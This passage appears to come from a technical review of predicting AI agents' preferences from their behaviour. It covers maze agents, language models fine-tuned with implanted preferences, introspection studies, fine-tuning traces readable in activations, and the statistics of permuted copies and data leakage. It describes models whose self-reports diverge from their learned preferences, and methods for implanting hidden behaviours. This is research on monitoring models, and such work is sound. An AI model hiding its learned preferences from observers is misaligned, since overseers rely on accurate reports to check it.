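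An example with two features, red and cross, shows how this produces the observed effects. Let w start at (0, 0), and set τ to 0.5, so that training stops at a value of 2. Let S be a diagonal matrix with 1 for red and 2 for cross, which makes the cross more salient. The goal is a red cross, so φ = (1, 1) and Sᵀφ = (1, 2), which has a squared length of 5. Training moves w along Sᵀφ until the value reaches 2, so w becomes (2/5) × (1, 2) = (0.4, 0.8). Multiplying w by S gives a value of 0.4 for red and 1.6 for cross, which add up to 2.

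If this agent places no value on blue or on rings and is given a choice between a blue cross and a red ring, it picks the blue cross with probability e^1.6 / (e^1.6 + e^0.4 + 1) = 0.67 and the red ring with probability 0.20. It reaches neither in the remaining 13% of episodes.

Suppose we add a stage in which the goal is red and treated as having no shape. This goal has φ = (1, 0), and its hyperplane is the line where the first latent variable equals 2.

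| Training | Final w | Value of red | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Red, then red cross | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red | (2, 0.8) | 2 | 1.6 |

In the second row, red alone has a value of 2 after the first stage. The red cross therefore starts the second stage at that value, and the agent learns nothing about crosses. In the third row, the agent first learns to value crosses and keeps that preference, because training on red does not change the second latent variable.

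Real first goals also have a shape, so the inhibition is only partial. If all features are equally salient, training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. The red cross then starts at 1 and has to gain another 1, split equally between red and cross. Red ends at 1.5 and cross at 0.5, half of what cross would get without the first stage. Brown and Young note that this resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model, a long-standing psychological model of animal conditioning, which also predicts that an already learned signal blocks learning about a new one.

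A distractor changes the direction of the update. For a goal g and a distractor d, with Π_g and Π_d the probabilities of going to each, the direction becomes

(1 − Π_g) Sᵀφ_g − Π_d Sᵀφ_d

Suppose the goal is a red cross, the distractor is a red ring, all features are equally salient and each of the three outcomes starts with a probability of 1/3. The cross then gains 2/3, red gains 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and the ring loses 1/3. Without the distractor, red and cross would gain equally. In the model, a distractor that shares the goal's colour therefore leads the agent to rely more on shape. Researchers who want an agent to prefer crosses could train it with such a distractor to make its preference label more accurate.

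Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers to the agents' choices: τ, a common starting value for w, and the 55 adjustable entries of S. Each feature's strength is its diagonal entry in SSᵀ. For shapes, it was 8.88 for the cross, 6.14 for the ring, 6.12 for the plus sign and 3.50 for the diamond. Red, at 4.52, falls between the plus sign and the diamond. The other entries of SSᵀ show how training on one feature changes the value of another. For example, training on diamonds raises the value of circles, and training on rings lowers the value of crosses.

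These numbers agree with the two red agents above. If w starts at zero, the projection formula assigns 67% of a red cross's value to its shape and 33% to its colour. Colour accounts for 56% of a red diamond's value, and shape accounts for 87% of a black cross's value.

### How accurate the predictions are

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted frequencies of the three outcomes:

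loss = Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is the observed frequency of an outcome and q is its predicted probability. The loss is 0 for a perfect prediction. If an agent's choices split 60:20:20 and the predicted probability is one third for each outcome, the loss is 0.15.

Brown and Young compared their model with four altered versions. The simultaneous version ignores the order of the stages, and the memoryless version uses only the last stage. The diagonal version does not let training on one feature affect the value of another. The quadratic version is also diagonal but adds terms for combinations of features. They also calculated two lower bounds by fitting values directly to each agent's own choices, one for the 10 features and one for the 24 objects.

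| Method | Full fit | Cross-validation | Single-stage to two-stage | No distractor to distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.1513 | 0.1532 | 0.1851 | 0.1535 |
| Simultaneous | 0.1534 | 0.1554 | 0.2018 | 0.1577 |
| Quadratic | 0.1605 | 0.1637 | 0.2009 | 0.1653 |
| Diagonal | 0.1765 | 0.1786 | 0.2069 | 0.1762 |
| Memoryless | 0.2041 | 0.2073 | 0.2644 | 0.1900 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.3679 | 0.3679 | 0.3776 | 0.3656 |
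| Lower bound, values per feature | 0.1247 | – | – | – |
| Lower bound, values per object | 0.0921 | – | – | – |

The full fit uses the same 298 agents for fitting and testing. Cross-validation holds out a quarter of the training histories at a time, and the loss rises by only 0.0019, less than its standard error of 0.0031. The model therefore predicts agents outside the fitting data about as well as those in it, although their histories are new combinations of goals that also appear in the fitting data. The last two columns report harder tests. In one, Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained in a single stage and predicted those trained in two. In the other, they fitted it only to agents trained without distractors and predicted those trained with them.

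On the full fit, the model closes 89% of the gap between equal probabilities and the lower bound for features, and 79% for objects. But equal probabilities are an easy baseline to beat. Most agents ignore most objects, so a predictor that predicted the population's average choices for every agent would probably do much better than 0.3679 without any training history, and the table doesn't include one. The memoryless version is a stricter comparison, and its higher loss in every column supports the finding that early training matters.

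The evidence about order is weaker. The simultaneous version does almost as well on the full fit, and Brown and Young conclude that order accounts for a fairly small part of the variation in preferences. The difference is larger (0.1851 against 0.2018) when the model predicts two-stage agents from single-stage ones.

The predictor also correctly predicts the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. The figure drops to 79.03% when only episodes in which the agent reached an object are counted, probably because this second calculation includes more pairs in which the agent rarely reached either object, so a few episodes determine which one it seems to prefer.

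### One seed per agent

Brown and Young state several limits. They used one network architecture, one learning algorithm, one kind of maze and at most two stages of training. The preference for shape may be specific to convolutional networks, and the assumption that an object's value is the sum of its features' values may fail for more complicated goals. They also ran each training history with only one random seed, intending the symmetries among the histories to substitute for extra seeds.

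Averaging makes up for the missing seeds better when it covers more agents. If the seed shifts an agent's score for a feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of 150 points, the average over 25 agents has a standard error of 30. But Brown and Young's comparison of shapes and colours uses the 12 single-stage agents without distractors, which gives three agents for each shape and four for each colour. With three agents, the standard error would be 87 points. In a case study of two agents, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of 212 points from the seeds alone.

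Evidence from image classifiers suggests that the preference for shape would survive a change of seed. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues trained 15 copies of one network from different seeds (*Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, 2017). They tested whether each network grouped an object with one of the same shape or one of the same colour. All 15 favoured shape, choosing it 62.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points, or two or three of the 50 test cases. The strength of the preference varied with the seed even though the networks' classification accuracy was nearly identical.

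The maze agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek varied much more. Most of the 100 agents trained on a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but when the choice was between the gem and a green line, many chose the line and others the gem. The researchers think that some agents had learned to detect the yellow line mainly by its red component and others by its green one. Seeds that appear to make no difference with one pair of objects can therefore matter a great deal with another. The researchers also trained 512 agents on a white line and found only one that was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If such an agent appeared in Brown and Young's population, nobody could tell whether its preference came from its training history or its seed.

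Permutations can stand in for seeds only when the goals are interchangeable. Crosses and rings are not, because the network learns crosses more easily. A difference between a cross agent and a ring agent therefore mixes the effect of shape with the effect of the seed. Red and blue are interchangeable, but Brown and Young left out blue second goals, which removed many of the matching pairs. Among the 108 agents without distractors, 20 pairs remain that differ only by exchanging red and blue. Four are single-stage pairs, such as red cross and blue cross, and 16 are two-stage pairs with a black second goal. Each pair is equivalent to two agents with the same training history but different seeds. Comparing the scores within each pair, with red and blue exchanged, would estimate how much the seed matters without any new training.

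Such an estimate would also show how much the predictor could improve. Its loss of 0.1513 is 0.0266 above the lower bound for features. Part of that gap may come from flaws in the model, and the rest from differences between seeds. No predictor can recover those differences from the training history alone, because it must make the same prediction for every agent with the same history.

In an extreme case, half the agents with the same history always choose colour and the other half always choose shape. The best prediction from the history alone is then 50% for each, with a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. An observer that watches behaviour could tell which group an agent belongs to after seeing it make one such choice.

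## Language models trained to hold chosen preferences

Many of Brown and Young's maze agents trained with one object at a time and never had to choose, which left their preferences partly to chance. With language models, researchers can train on choices directly. They decide on a preference, generate a small dataset of decisions that express it, and fine-tune a copy of an existing model by continuing its training on that dataset. They then give the copy new choices to check that it learned the preference.

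### Random weights for five attributes

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Each character had its own kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed in the same five attributes, and for each character the researchers drew five weights at random, with every value from −100 to 100 equally likely. A negative weight means that the character wants less of something. The character chooses the option with the higher score

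score = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + w₃o₃ + w₄o₄ + w₅o₅

where wᵢ is the weight of attribute i and oᵢ is the option's value for it, rescaled by the attribute's range.

Here is one choice with made-up weights. The contribution of each attribute is its weight times the rescaled difference between the condos.

| Attribute | Range | Condo A | Condo B | (A − B) / range | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
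| Floor area (m²) | 50–150 | 120 | 70 | 0.5 | −60 | −30 |
| Ceiling height (m) | 2.4–3.4 | 2.6 | 3.1 | −0.5 | 80 | −40 |
| Sunlight (hours a day) | 0–10 | 8 | 4 | 0.4 | 100 | 40 |
| Walkability (points) | 0–100 | 90 | 60 | 0.3 | 40 | 12 |
| Noise (decibels) | 30–70 | 40 | 50 | −0.25 | −20 | 5 |

The contributions add up to −13, so the character chooses condo B. Most people would probably choose A, which is larger, sunnier, quieter and in a more walkable area. If the weight for floor area were 60 instead of −60, the total would be 47 and the character would choose A. Because the weights are random, a model can't work them out from what people usually like.

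The training data contained 50 choices for each character and never mentioned the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then gave each model another 50 choices per character, each in a separate conversation, and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind its answers:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁d₁ + … + β₅d₅)))

Here dᵢ is the rescaled difference from the table, and the regression finds the βs that best fit the choices. The random weights correspond to a trained reward, and the βs, or learned weights, are the measured preference.

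Finally, the researchers asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute, using ten prompts per character and averaging the answers. The model made no choices in these conversations, so it couldn't infer the weights from its earlier choices. The researchers also asked the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the same questions.

| Correlation with the learned weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
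|---|---|---|
| Target weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Original model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the models trained on the true weights of half the characters and then reported on the other half. This training also improved their reports about 100 new characters with no implanted preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

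Someone using these reports to predict an agent's choices would be right about 1 − arccos(r)/π of the time, where r is the correlation between the reported weights and the agent's own. This rough estimate assumes that the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction. For GPT-4o, it gives 53% with the original model's reports, 68% with the fine-tuned model's and 77% after the extra training, compared with 50% for guessing.

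The correlation of 0.84 between target and learned weights may understate how well the preferences were learned. As with rewards, choices depend on the proportions of the weights but not their size. The correlation is calculated over all 500 weights together, including those of characters whose five weights were all small, so even a model that always chose correctly would have a correlation below 1.

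In each model, all 100 characters share one network, and the name in the prompt determines which preference applies. For testing an observer, the characters are like the settings of a tunable network.

### Accurate choices without accurate reports

A model can learn a preference without being able to report it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with five sizes of Qwen3, a family of openly available models. At every size, the learned weights came to correlate with the target weights at about 0.9. Only the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report them. In the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the reports ended up negatively correlated with the choices, and the researchers have no firm explanation.

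After some tuning of the training settings, the largest model did learn to report its preferences, but much later than it learned to choose according to them. After 1,000 training steps, its learned weights correlated with the target at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its learned weights at only 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. Gemma-4, another open model family, showed no such delay. In 15 training runs with different settings, either both correlations rose together or the reports stayed inaccurate. Only the larger of the two Gemma models ever learned both to choose well and to report accurately.

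Asking the models about their preferences would therefore be a poor way to check a population. Researchers would wrongly discard many models that had learned the intended preference, or label some with its opposite. Choices are a better check, and researchers need fewer of them if they can see the probability the model gives each answer. A 98% probability for option A is more informative than 52%, although both lead to the same choice. Atkinson and colleagues used these probabilities and needed only 16 choices per character.

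They also made 64 models that each learned a single new character's preference. Instead of changing all the weights, they trained small add-ons called low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + BA

Training changes only A and B. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. A rank-2 adapter, the size used here, contains 2 × (5,000 + 5,000) = 20,000 numbers, or 0.08% as many. Each adapter trained for only 24 steps.

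The 64 models form 32 pairs. Both members of a pair learned the same character from the same data, but one adapter was added to the model from step 1,000 and the other to the model from step 3,000. The researchers kept only pairs in which both models chose well and only the later one reported accurately. An observer should therefore predict both models' choices about equally well, even though the earlier one reports its preference inaccurately.

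Atkinson and colleagues then measured which parts of each adapter mattered for choosing and which for reporting. These parts overlapped more in the accurate reporters, with an average similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.08 in the other group. The two groups' ranges of similarity scores overlapped, so the measure separates the groups on average but does not reliably show whether an individual model reports accurately.

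### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

An earlier paper, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), compared how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well another model predicts it. The researchers asked models about their answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, they asked what the second character of a model's answer would be if it were given a list of animals to continue. The model had to reply without first writing out the answer or any reasoning. The researchers checked its prediction by giving it the prompt in a separate conversation.

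They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 70B on 30,000 examples of such questions about itself. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same kind of examples about Llama, and tested both models on six datasets left out of training. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was the stronger model overall, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain the gap. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. More training examples did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

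In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On prompts where fine-tuning had changed the model's answer, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. If it had only memorised facts about itself during the earlier training, its predictions should have kept matching the old answers.

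The advantage did not extend to every kind of behaviour. Models could not predict properties of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. GPT-4o was slightly better (76.5%) than Llama itself (74.5%) at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?"

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict itself by computing its answer internally and then identifying the property it was asked about. This would explain the failures with long answers, which a model cannot fully compute before it starts writing. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such self-simulation would not be introspection in the strong sense, because the model need not represent its own internal states as such. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise interprets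 the result as evidence that models are better at modelling themselves than other models, but not that they are aware of their own processing.

The comparison is useful for behavioural prediction whichever of these readings is right. The self-predicting model contains the network that produces the behaviour, while the other model has only examples, like an ordinary observer. The gap in their accuracy suggests how much of an agent's behaviour an observer fails to learn from those examples. However, each observer trained on a single agent, so the experiment tests how well it predicts that agent in new situations, not how well it predicts new agents.

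Similarity between models complicates the comparison. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that one model may predict another badly because the two had different training data or learn in different ways. Atkinson and colleagues report that in that paper's experiments on judgements about language, similarity between models explained most of the apparent advantage of self-report.

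*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It gave a predictor either a model's explanation of its own behaviour or another model's explanation of that behaviour. The model's own explanations helped the predictor more in every model family tested, even when the other model was stronger. But the other model always came from a different family, so the comparison could not show whether a closely related model would have explained the behaviour just as well.

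### Larger sets of models

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of models with implanted behaviours, with 682 training models in eight categories. In one category, each of the 98 models follows a simple rule for a certain kind of problem, such as always buying the cheapest home. In the condo example, this rule would be a negative weight for price and zero for everything else. To produce the training data, another language model answered varied versions of the problem while following the rule. A third model then rewrote the answers to remove any mention of the rule but kept the choices and the reasoning. Each of the 98 models trained on 450 to 1,000 rewritten answers.

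Shenoy and colleagues then trained a single adapter that makes any of these models describe its implanted behaviour when asked. On models left out of the adapter's training, the descriptions were correct 37.7% of the time at the smallest Qwen3 size and 77.3% at 14 billion weights. The adapter is attached to the model it describes, so it has access to more than behaviour, unlike an observer, but it must also generalise from familiar models to new ones.

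The number of categories in training mattered more than the number of models in each. When the researchers increased the categories from one to seven, accuracy on held-out models rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. In another experiment, they kept all the categories but used only 40% of the models in each, and most of the accuracy remained.

The adapter also often describes a behaviour it was trained on when a model has none of those behaviours. An observer could fail in the same way, by assigning every unfamiliar agent the nearest preference from the observer's training population.

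*WaXup* (2026) extends such a training set by averaging the weights of fine-tuned models. This takes little compute, but the new models are mixtures of existing ones. Researchers would still have to measure the new models' preferences, because averaging two models' weights does not necessarily average their preferences.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a single topic can leave traces that reveal the topic even when the model is doing something unrelated. A predictor may then recognise how researchers built the agent without inferring what it prefers. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) looked for such traces in 33 fine-tuned models made from seven original models. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to give bad advice, six played a word-guessing game, and one had acquired a preference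 for cats from training on number sequences.

The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. They recorded the activations (the numbers passing through the network) at a layer halfway through the network for each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of each text. They subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over all the texts. Although the texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, the average difference contained information about it.

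One way to read the difference is to translate it into the tokens it most resembles. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training topic, depending on the model. Another way is to exaggerate the difference's effect by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. With this addition, the cat-preferring model wrote about cat coffee when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

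Minder and colleagues gave these readings to another language model and asked it to work out what each of the 33 models had been trained on. It identified the general aim of the training in 91% of cases when it could ask the models up to five questions, and in 82% when it could ask none. Without the readings, it succeeded in only 39% of cases, even with up to 50 questions. It also recognised the preference for cats from the readings alone, without seeing the model choose between animals.

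An observer that sees only behaviour can't read activations, but it may still recognise the training topic from what the model writes. This matters if topics in the population are linked to preferences. For example, if every model trained on homes prefers the cheapest and every model trained on databases prefers the largest, a predictor can infer the preference from the topic. Shenoy and colleagues' rules may have this weakness, since they wrote each rule for a particular kind of problem and some rules are easy to guess. They took precautions against such cues, citing Minder and colleagues, but the data for the 98 rule-following models contained no examples without the rule. Plunkett and colleagues' random weights are safer, because knowing that Macbeth chooses condos does not reveal whether he wants a large one.

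Researchers could also train a second model with all the weights reversed. Reversing the weights reverses every choice, so they could reuse the same questions and swap the answers A and B in the training data. The two models would then have opposite preferences about the same topic. A predictor that recognises only the topic would make the same prediction for both, so it would be right exactly half the time. One of the two models will usually be closer to the original model's preferences, so researchers should check that both learned their weights equally well.

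Another check is to test a simple predictor that sees only the question. Singh and colleagues applied this control to experiments where models predicted labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so success did not require access to the activations.

### Mixing in unrelated data

Minder and colleagues think that the traces are a form of overfitting. Because every training example concerns the same topic, a model can improve by keeping that topic active constantly. When they removed the average difference from the activations, the models predicted the fine-tuning data worse, and two of the three models tested predicted ordinary text better.

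Their main remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training data. They kept 40,000 examples about the false facts and added up to 80,000 pieces of web text. Even one unrelated text for every ten examples greatly weakened the traces. With two unrelated texts for every example, text written with the exaggerated difference was hardly more similar to the training data than ordinary output was. The added text also weakened learning, especially in a small Llama model, which absorbed less of the false facts. Using fewer examples weakened learning in a similar way, and a method that suppresses particular concepts during training helped little. Researchers implanting a preference would have to repeat the test with new choices each time they changed the mixture.

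Broader training leaves fewer traces. Minder and colleagues found few or none after the general training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. Prediction methods that work on implanted preferences may therefore not work on ordinary behaviour.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with behaviour that nobody had implanted. In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. A predictor saw the original conversation and had to judge whether an edit like this would change the behaviour. It could use one of three tools that describe a model's activations in words or as labelled features.

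None of the tools improved its predictions, although the same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests with narrowly fine-tuned models. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with predictors from three companies. The lack of traces may be only part of the explanation, because the tasks also differ. The earlier task was to identify what behaviour a model had learned, and this one was to identify what causes it.

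### Predicting a model from another family

Fine-tuned copies of one model share nearly everything except the changes made by fine-tuning, which can be small. A rank-8 adapter, the size Atkinson and colleagues used to train 100 characters at once, has only 0.32% as many parameters as a 5,000 × 5,000 weight matrix. Fine-tuning can reverse a model's choices between condos, but much of its other behaviour still comes from the original model. The copies' behaviour is therefore correlated, so a hundred of them provide less evidence about language models in general than a hundred unrelated models would.

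Suppose the original model tends to choose the first option when two are nearly equal. Its copies will probably share this tendency, and an observer trained on some of them can use it to predict the rest. A model from another family with the same implanted preference weights may favour the second option instead. The observer could then infer those weights correctly and still get most of the close choices wrong.

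Model families also differ in how they respond to the same training. Atkinson and colleagues saw a long delay between accurate choices and accurate reports in Qwen3 but not in Gemma-4, and unrelated data weakened learning much more in one of Minder and colleagues' models than in the others. A predictor may therefore rely on patterns in one family that do not hold in another. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter is even more closely tied to its original model, because it consists of changes to that model's weight matrices.

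Researchers can test how much an observer depends on the shared original by implanting the same set of preferences in several families and leaving one family out of the observer's training. Suppose the observer correctly predicts 80% of choices by new copies from the familiar families and 60% by copies from the omitted family. If both groups learned their preferences equally well and choose equally consistently, the 20-point gap reflects what the observer learned about the familiar families rather than about the preferences.

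## Counting independent agents and keeping copies apart

ToMnet's 120 test agents are permuted copies of 30 networks, but Rabinowitz and colleagues make this clear only in the appendix. Their main text describes the agents as three species, each with four preferred objects and ten random seeds, which a reader could take to mean 120 training runs.

The larger number is a valid count, because a copy that walks to pink behaves differently from an original that walks to blue. But if a network is erratic and the observer predicts one of its copies badly, it will probably predict the other three badly too, so an average score over 120 such agents is less precise than one over 120 separately trained agents.

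### How many agents the copies are worth

Statisticians call a group of related measurements a cluster. Here each network is a cluster, and the measurements are the observer's average losses on its four copies. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, shows how similar the measurements in a cluster are. It is 1 if all copies of a network have the same loss, and 0 if their losses are no more alike than those of unrelated agents.

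Suppose the loss varies between agents with variance σ². The average over the m copies of one network then has the variance

(1/m²) · [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/m) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first term in the left-hand bracket comes from the m separate losses, and the second from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of copies, each with covariance ρσ². For m independent agents, the variance would be σ²/m. The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ, known as the design effect, is therefore the price of using copies. Dividing the number of agents n by it gives the effective sample size:

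n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

One ToMnet species has n = 40 and m = 4. The last column below assumes the losses have a standard deviation of 0.2.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error of the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 0.032 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 16 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 0.063 |

For all 120 test agents, the effective sample sizes are 120, 48 and 30.

We can't calculate ρ from the published losses because they are averages over all the agents. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, which uses the same formula to plan studies of students in seminar groups, puts most values of ρ between 0 and 0.2. ρ is probably much higher for permuted copies, which share every weight, than for students who share a teacher. It should be close to 1 for the blind agents, because the four copies of a blind network have the same policy and their losses differ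 only through the mazes they were given. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* similarly notes that if all the patients in a practice were identical, there would be no advantage in measuring more than one.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated how clustering affects the standard errors of language model tests. One test, MGSM, has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, so its 2,500 questions resemble permuted copies. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, while allowing for the clusters gave 1.62, which makes the variance about 3.5 times as large. Setting 1 + 9ρ equal to 3.5 gives a ρ of 0.28, and the 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, allowing for the clusters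 tripled the standard error.

In large clusters, even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size (n_eff). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, n_eff is only 29% of the number of prompts. The reduction would be the same for an observer tested on 25 settings of each tunable network with the same ρ. The paper also cautions that n_eff is only an approximation when researchers substitute it into formulas for counts of successes and failures.

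### Splitting before copying

Rabinowitz and colleagues split the 20 networks in each condition before permuting them. Suppose they had permuted first and then split the 80 copies at random into two halves of 40. Take any agent in the test half. Of the other 79 agents, 39 are also in the test half, so the probability that all three of its siblings (the other copies of its network) are there too is

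(39/79) × (38/78) × (37/77) = 0.116

The remaining 88% of test agents, or about 35 of the 40, would have at least one sibling in training. On average, only about one of the 20 networks would be completely new to the observer.

The observer could then recognise a network by its habits, such as the side on which it passes walls, and predict the test agent from what it had learned about the sibling. A good score would partly reflect memory of familiar networks. Machine learning researchers call this kind of error data leakage. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) cites reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. One example is a study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but had data from the same patients in its training and test sets.

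Kapoor and Narayanan allow dependence between training and test data when the claim is about data with that same dependence. Siblings may therefore appear in both the training and test sets when testing new preferences in familiar networks, but not when testing new networks.

Adding artificial data points before splitting the data into training and test sets can greatly inflate a classifier's score. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) generated 10,000 random points and labelled a random 10% of them positive, so there was nothing to learn. They then added artificial positive points by interpolating between existing ones, a common method. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a classifier scored 0.48 when they split the data before adding these points and 0.95 when they split it afterwards.

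Vandewiele and colleagues also repeated eleven studies that predict premature birth from electrical recordings of the uterus. Seven of these had reported scores on the same scale, between 0.89 and 0.99. They could get close to the published results only by adding artificial data before splitting the data. When they split the data first, the eleven methods scored between 0.47 and 0.62.

Leakage between relatives does not always have such a large effect. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, predicted people's age, attention problems and reasoning scores from brain scans, and measured accuracy by the correlation between predicted and true values. Allowing members of the same family in both the training and test data raised the correlation by at most 0.02 in the full datasets. In a dataset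 of only twins, it rose by 0.04 for age and 0.02 for the other two measures. Duplicating 20% of the participants had a much larger effect. In one dataset, it raised the correlation by 0.28 for attention problems, which the scans had not predicted at all, but by only 0.04 for age, which they had predicted well.

Permuted copies probably fall between twins and duplicates. They share all their weights, but an observer shown the real maze sees them walk to different objects. Leakage should also be more widespread than it was with the families, because most people in the full datasets had no relative there, whereas every permuted agent has three siblings. If the pattern for duplicates holds, leakage would inflate scores most for the observers that had learned least.

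Researchers can sometimes check for this afterwards. *Prediction of suicidal ideation and attempt in 9 and 10 year-old children* removed test children who had a family member in the training set and compared the new score with the score after removing the same number of children at random. This check works when few test cases have relatives in training. If permuted copies were split at random, the check would leave only about five of 40 agents.

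*How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) recommends the stricter rule of keeping all artificially varied data out of the test set, because a model can learn peculiarities of the variants and testing on variants would not reveal this. Under that rule, ToMnet's test set should have contained only the 30 original networks. The rule seems too strict here because, when objects are interchangeable, a pink-preferring copy is as typical as a network trained to prefer pink. And if all the original networks preferred blue, testing on them alone would not show whether the observer could infer preferences.

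### What the copies add to a test

Permuting gives every preference the same number of agents, so an observer can't score well by always predicting the most popular object. It also separates preferences from other habits. Suppose researchers instead train ten networks for each of four objects, and each network is equally likely to follow walls on its left or its right. Each group of ten has an 11% chance of splitting 8 to 2 or more unevenly, and the chance that at least one of the four groups does is 37%. If eight of the ten blue-preferring networks follow walls on the right, an observer can learn to guess blue from the side an agent follows.

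With permuted copies, each network yields one agent with each preference. Among agents that follow walls in the same way, exactly a quarter prefer blue, a quarter pink and so on. The observer therefore can't infer an agent's preference from how it follows walls, and has to learn it from the objects the agent approaches.

Balance also removes some chance variation from the score. Suppose every agent always reaches its favourite, and an observer predicts blue for all of them. The observer is right about one copy of each network and wrong about the other three. Its accuracy is therefore 25% for every network, and the choice of networks doesn't affect its score. In this case ρ is −1/3 and the design effect is 0.

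Copies are especially useful for comparing preferences. To find out whether an observer predicts blue-preferring agents better than pink-preferring ones, researchers can subtract the two losses within each network, so that differences in skill between networks largely cancel out. Miller gives the standard error of such a paired comparison as

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · r)

where r is the correlation between the paired scores. If both standard errors are 0.063 and r is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.063, compared with 0.089 for two unrelated groups of networks. The correlation that makes the overall average less precise makes this comparison more precise.

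### When a copy is the original in other mazes

Some observers treat all objects alike by design. If we swap blue and pink everywhere in such an observer's input, its forecast of the agent's moves stays the same, and its forecasts for blue and pink swap. A permuted copy does in maze s what the original does in the relabelled maze σs. The observer therefore makes equivalent forecasts for the copy in s and the original in σs, and has the same loss on both, as long as the past episodes are relabelled too. Testing it on four copies is equivalent to testing it on the original in four times as many mazes.

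ToMnet, by contrast, received a separate input layer for each object, and nothing in its design forced it to treat the objects alike. Testing on the copies could therefore show whether it had learned to handle every object. But its training population was balanced, so it may have learned to treat the objects nearly alike. In that case, the 120 test agents provided little more evidence than 30 would have.

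More mazes reduce only part of the uncertainty. If the observer makes K independent predictions about each of N networks, the variance of its average loss is

(V_between + V_within / K) / N

where V_between is the variance between networks and V_within the variance between predictions about the same network. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.1 between networks and 0.5 within them. With ten networks and 100 predictions about each, the standard error is 0.035. Four times as many predictions, whether from copies or from extra mazes, reduce it only to 0.033. Twenty networks with 100 predictions each reduce it to 0.025, with half as many predictions in total.

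### Losses on seen and unseen agents

Rabinowitz and colleagues compared ToMnet's losses on new episodes by its training agents with its losses on the 120 test agents. They did this for the complete observer and for versions without the character net, which summarises an agent's past episodes, or the mental-state net, which summarises the current one. They also shuffled the summaries, so that the observer made its forecast for one agent using the summary of another. These are the losses for predicting the next action:

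| Observer | Agents seen in training | Unseen agents |
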